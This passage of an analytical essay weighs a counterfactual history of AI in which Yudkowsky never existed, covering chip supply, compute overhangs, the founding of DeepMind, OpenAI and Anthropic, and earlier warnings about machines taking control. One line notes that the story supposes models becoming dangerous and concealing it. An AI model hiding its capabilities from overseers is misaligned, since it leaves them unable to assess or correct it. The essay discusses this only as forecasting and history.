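By the six criteria described earlier, the story's main fault is that it changes too much. Manheim wants to know what happens without Yudkowsky's influence, but his story also requires that Hinton and Russell never worry and that DeepMind not exist. Removing Yudkowsky's influence wouldn't obviously have prevented DeepMind. Shane Legg, who founded it with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had his own reasons for thinking AGI was possible. He told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that recent progress fitted his 2008 thesis, which drew on Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that adds search and rewards to a perfect predictor of sequences. At the end of 2011, Legg thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, and the mean of his estimate was 2028. Someone with those beliefs would probably have tried to build AGI somewhere.

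The chip industry is a larger problem. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the story, production trouble during the pandemic and pressure from European regulators lead it to license this technology to Intel, Nvidia, TSMC and others, and by 2026 they are all expanding production. Yudkowsky's absence would not cause any of that, so it is a second point of divergence, and the story depends on it because companies can't scale up suddenly without many chips. If ASML keeps its monopoly, a company that discovers scaling in 2026 has to wait for hardware. Its progress would be later and slower, which is much closer to the view Manheim was arguing against.

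He argues more broadly that a delay builds up an *overhang*, a stock of cheap hardware and good methods that companies can exploit all at once when they start spending.

Suppose that every year, spending normally triples, and better chips and methods together quadruple the effective compute that each dollar buys. Effective compute, the quantity in Cotra's forecast, then grows twelvefold a year. If companies instead hold their spending flat for three years and raise it 81-fold in the fourth, it reaches the level it would have reached anyway. If chips and methods have improved as usual, effective compute also catches up completely, growing 324-fold in that single year, which is Manheim's late and explosive takeoff.

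But chips and methods improve partly because companies spend money on AI. If these improvements had made each dollar go only twice as far every year, instead of four times, the companies would still be behind by a factor of (4/2)⁴, or 16, at the end of the fourth year, which is about 13 months of normal progress. MIT FutureTech found that most efficiency gains come from methods that help more at larger scales, so researchers who trained only small models would probably have missed much of the benefit. An overhang is therefore plausible, but it would probably recover only part of the lost time.

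The story's later years also depend on eight separate steps. Companies must ignore scaling until the mid-2020s, rediscover it, find enough chips and spend billions without attracting attention. The models must then become dangerous and conceal it, while regulators stick to narrow rules and protests over lost jobs fail. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all eight is about 17%. As with *AI 2027*, the story's conclusion can still be right if events take a different path.

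One combination of events is hard to believe at any probability, or "incongruent" in Gloor's terms. By 2026, chipmakers are selling every processor they can make, and gamers can't buy graphics cards. By 2027, people are protesting because AI has taken their jobs. Yet hardly any analyst, journalist or politician asks what the big companies are building.

### Who influenced the founding of the companies

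Yudkowsky's role in DeepMind's early funding is well documented. In 2010 the company's three founders wanted to build AGI, and few people were interested in paying for it. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), all three had some connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm became the first major investors, with £1.4 million (about $2.25 million). The founders were also thinking about danger from the start. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a history of the company, told Yascha Mounk that Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on safety (*Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*).

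1843 magazine's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis spending a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, a conference Thiel funded, because he needed one minute of Thiel's time. He had learned that Thiel loved chess, and planned to start the conversation by mentioning his own past as a junior champion. Someone that determined might have reached Thiel without an introduction, but the conference would have been harder to replace. It brought together people who took AGI seriously when very few investors did. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, owned the conference's name until 2012.

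Elon Musk's involvement began with a warning from Hassabis. When they met in about 2012, Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. He later boasted about the investment to Larry Page, who ran Google, and this may have helped prompt Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's history.

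OpenAI grew out of that purchase. In July 2015 Musk and Page argued at a party about whether AI would destroy humanity, and Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, which led to OpenAI. Mallaby says that Musk and Altman's early discussions were all about being safer than DeepMind. Fortune (2023) gives a more commercial reason, the founders' fear that Google would gain a monopoly. Both accounts can be true, since someone who thinks AI is dangerous has an extra reason to oppose one company owning it. But fear of a monopoly could have motivated a rival laboratory even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

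Anthropic came out of a dispute inside OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had ties to the effective altruists, led work on the language model GPT-3 and thought a 2019 deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. He and some colleagues asked the board to remove Altman. When that failed, they left, and in 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic, intending to run it under much tighter controls. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes Yudkowsky as a key thinker behind effective altruism, so his influence reached Anthropic through that movement as well as through OpenAI.

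OpenAI was founded in reaction to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Anthropic in reaction to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Without DeepMind, the other two would probably not have existed in anything like their present form, so the three cases are not independent evidence of Yudkowsky's importance. Manheim is therefore justified in removing all three together from the counterfactual history, but only if DeepMind depended on Yudkowsky.

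### Did the warnings speed up AI?

On February 3, 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, according to the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which reproduced the tweet. Altman was not a neutral witness, since Yudkowsky had been accusing people like him of risking everyone's lives and is unlikely to have welcomed the credit. But his claim about DeepMind agrees with the reporting by Metz and colleagues.

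According to Burden et al., Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to create safe superintelligence, and the institute only later turned to the dangers. It also sponsored some of researcher Ben Goertzel's early AGI work, as Liron Shapira mentioned when interviewing Goertzel. So taking Yudkowsky out of history removes an advocate of AGI as well as a critic. The sponsorship probably made little difference, because today's language models came from other research.

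Concern about safety also helped increase the number of competitors. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into one careful project. DeepMind's founders made Google agree to an independent ethics board, which first met at SpaceX in August 2015. Musk and Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there. Within months Musk had helped start a rival, OpenAI, whose board Hoffman later joined, and Hassabis felt double-crossed. According to the *Book review*, OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI to be more careful, was about to release a similar product.

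However, large companies had begun competing for AI researchers before most of these events. In 2012, after Hinton and two students published their results on image recognition, the Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million. They held an auction between Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. DeepMind soon dropped out, and the three researchers stopped the bidding at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published two years later, and OpenAI was founded three years later. Thiel stopped investing in DeepMind at about the time of the auction, partly because he liked unpopular bets and AI had become too mainstream.

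Altman remembers the period differently. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he said AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about it. The two memories are compatible, because companies could pay millions for researchers who worked on image recognition and still think AGI was a goal for cranks. Altman also has some reason to remember his own project as bolder than it was. But if he is right, early enthusiasts and worriers affected what people were trying to build more than whether they worked on neural networks.

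Estimates of the computation used in the largest training runs provide a check that doesn't rely on memory. Those reproduced by Burden et al. show it doubling about every two years until around 2010 (growing roughly 1.4 times a year), every 5.7 months until about 2015 (4.3 times a year), and every 9.9 months after that (2.3 times a year). Growth therefore accelerated sharply before OpenAI existed and slowed at about the time it was founded. The chips also had a separate history. Nvidia started as one of at least 35 companies trying to build a specialised chip for video games, and its first chip failed so badly that it laid off most of its staff, according to the London Review of Books.

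The best evidence for a longer delay is that DeepMind was slow to scale up language models. In his thesis, Legg had suggested testing a machine's intelligence by how well it fills in missing words, which is close to how companies now train language models. DeepMind also had talented researchers and Google's money. Yet it underestimated the benefits of scale around 2019 and fell behind, partly because Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's approach as brute force. Scaling was evidently not obvious even to a laboratory with these advantages. Bill Gates, who no longer ran Microsoft but kept in touch with its leaders, also doubted that language models would work, and changed his mind only after GPT-4 got 59 out of 60 questions right on a biology test in August 2022.

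Without OpenAI, someone else would have had to make the same unfashionable bet. Google, which had invented the transformer, could have made it, but large companies are often slow to back an idea that their own experts dislike. If neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had existed, a delay of one to three years seems more likely than six months. If a similar company had appeared in OpenAI's place, six months might be about right. A delay of decades is hard to believe, because so many companies were already buying talent and hardware.

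Mallaby leans towards thinking that such a race was inevitable, partly because of competition with China. The reviewer of his book disagrees, pointing out that much of Mallaby's own evidence shows Altman and Musk starting a race for reasons that had nothing to do with China.

### Who else saw the danger

Several people warned about intelligent machines before Yudkowsky, and others did after him. How much we can learn from them about a history without him depends on where they got the idea.

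| Who | What they warned of | What influenced them |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Butler, 1863 | Machines might come to rule over people | Darwin's theory of evolution |
| Alan Turing, 1951 | Machines should be expected to take control at some stage | Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* he mentioned |
| Norbert Wiener, 1960 | A machine might pursue a purpose that is not what its makers really want | Early learning machines, and old tales of wishes that go wrong |
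| I. J. Good, 1965 | An "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind | His wartime work with Turing |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Human extinction, if people can't prevent or confine the explosion | Good |
| Stuart Russell, 2014 | Scientists were not taking superhuman AI seriously enough | Wiener and Good, but also Yudkowsky's work |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | Machines might soon surpass people and escape their control | Recent language models, after years of hearing the arguments |

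None of the five warnings from before 2000 depended on Yudkowsky, so they would all still exist without him. They have perhaps two separate origins. Turing knew Butler's work, Good knew Turing, and Vinge built on Good's work, while Wiener came to the problem by another route. That is enough to show that more than one intelligent person could work out the danger long before anyone could build a machine that posed it.

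Russell and Hinton are weaker evidence about that history because both had encountered the early warnings. Russell's standard textbook on AI, written with Peter Norvig, was discussing Yudkowsky's work by 2009. Bostrom had questioned Hinton years before Hinton raised the alarm. Hinton said then that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and when Bostrom asked why he continued his research, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton changed his mind in 2023 largely because of what he saw new models do, so he might have worried without Bostrom, but he already knew the arguments by then. One of Manheim's readers noted that almost anybody capable of finding the risk independently has probably met Yudkowsky's version of it, so we can no longer count how many people would have found it on their own.

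Having an idea is also much easier than getting others to work on it. Arthur Samuel, who wrote one of the programs that Wiener discussed, published a refutation within months, and no field of research followed. The first organisation devoted to the problem was founded 35 years after Good's essay. At a steady rate of one founding every 35 years, there was about a 65% chance that nobody would have started one between 2000 and 2015. The rate must have risen as AI improved, so this figure is too high for later years, but it shows that the existence of the idea does little to guarantee that anyone will work on it. Noddack's suggestion about the uranium nucleus went unused in much the same way.

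Respectable scientists gave the subject little support. The astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote *Our Final Century* about threats to civilisation, still placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it. Kurzweil was more famous and more widely read than Yudkowsky, but he was optimistic about controlling AI, and his books did not produce a comparable movement of people working on its dangers. This suggests Yudkowsky was harder to replace as an organiser than as a thinker.

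The podcast episode *EP 7: The Scouts* includes a participant's account of the debate over AI risk around 2015. Outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom were raising concerns, while AI researchers either weren't thinking about them or felt threatened and feared for their funding. The two groups mostly didn't talk, so each thought the other crazy or reckless. This gives Manheim's view some support, because it suggests that researchers did not worry by default. But the hostility may have been partly a reaction to how the outsiders argued. A warning from inside the field might have come later and met less resistance.

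There is strong evidence that someone would have noticed the danger in principle, and fairly good evidence that many more people would have worried once chatbots could hold a conversation. The reaction to ChatGPT described earlier drew on arguments that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already made popular, so it is only weak evidence of what people would have feared without those arguments. People might have focused on fraud, lost jobs or harm to children, and started worrying about the loss of human control much later.

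### A movement with different habits

Some people credit the early warnings mainly with shaping how people responded to AI risk, rather than with raising the alarm. One admirer argues that Yudkowsky and his allies tied AI safety to *rationalism*, a movement that tries to improve how people reason. In this view, somebody would still have taken up AI safety without them, but the people it attracted would have repeated whatever ideas were catchy, avoided disagreeing with their own allies and panicked too much to think carefully.

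Readers raised several doubts. Charity evaluators at GiveWell, who helped shape effective altruism, brought their own careful habits. The movement may also have attracted careful people more than it made them careful. Members of most groups think their group is unusually sensible, so insiders should discount their impressions. One critic thought the bad habits on the list described the present movement fairly well, especially members who work for AI companies and avoid calling for a halt.

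Some of the rationalist movement's habits are visible to outsiders. Yudkowsky and Christiano wrote down probabilities for their disagreement about the olympiad, and *AI 2027* received an unflattering grade from its own team. People in few other movements do this. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, however, people who feared extinction from AI were no better at near-term forecasts than people who didn't. Near-term forecasting is only one kind of reasoning, and many of those people were not rationalists, but the result doesn't support the idea that rationalists have better foresight.

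A stranger objection is that the warnings may have influenced AI itself. Language models learn from what people write, including decades of argument about hostile machines and the people trying to restrain them. One reader worried that this has taught models to expect conflict with humanity. But the reader acknowledged that without the movement, models would have learned from science fiction instead, which is not much friendlier, and thought the actual world was probably better.

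### Would the companies have behaved differently?

Early warnings changed the terms on which people founded and sold companies. DeepMind's founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered them more money but refused these conditions, and they sold to Google for $650 million. The *Book review* attributes their choice more to Google's promise of computing power and to Hassabis's impression that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality. Even so, founders who had never worried about AGI would have had no reason to ask for such a board.

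The founders' promises have not lasted as well. OpenAI began as a non-profit, but it needed money after Musk left in 2018, so Altman and his colleagues set up a for-profit company under it and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In November 2023 the board used the power the non-profit structure gave it to dismiss Altman. Investors and employees objected, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they thought it was too commercial, and two years later they accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

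Manheim's comparison between companies that started with a concern for safety and companies that didn't is hard to use as a test. A founder's concern evidently doesn't guarantee a careful company, since Musk had been warning about extinction for a decade when he founded xAI, whose chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. The warnings also influenced the companies in the other group, because their engineers have read the same arguments and can copy safety methods from competitors, which would make the effect of the warnings look smaller than it was. Cautious people also choose to work at companies with a cautious reputation, which would make the effect of the founders look larger.

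In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could train an AI by repeatedly choosing the better of two examples of its behaviour. Part of their aim was to solve the safety problem of giving an AI goals too complicated to write down. OpenAI later used this approach to make its language models follow instructions, and it was an important reason ChatGPT was pleasant to use. In the timeline without early warnings, companies neglect the method because it is expensive. They would probably still have found something like it, perhaps some years later, because customers prefer helpful answers. The example supports both Manheim's claim that safety researchers changed the product and his opponents' claim that they helped to sell it.

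One reader took the most favourable view of the outcome. Ten years earlier, this person had expected AGI to come from finance, or from companies such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook with no interest in the danger, and considered the lead of OpenAI and DeepMind a clear improvement. Whether it was an improvement depends on how those two companies act when caution conflicts with their interests. Private documents from the time are better evidence of that than their founders' interviews. On October 1, 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a small model that people could run on their own computers. He argued for doing it before the rival company Stability did, and wrote that one advantage was that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Willison reproduced it in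 July 2026.
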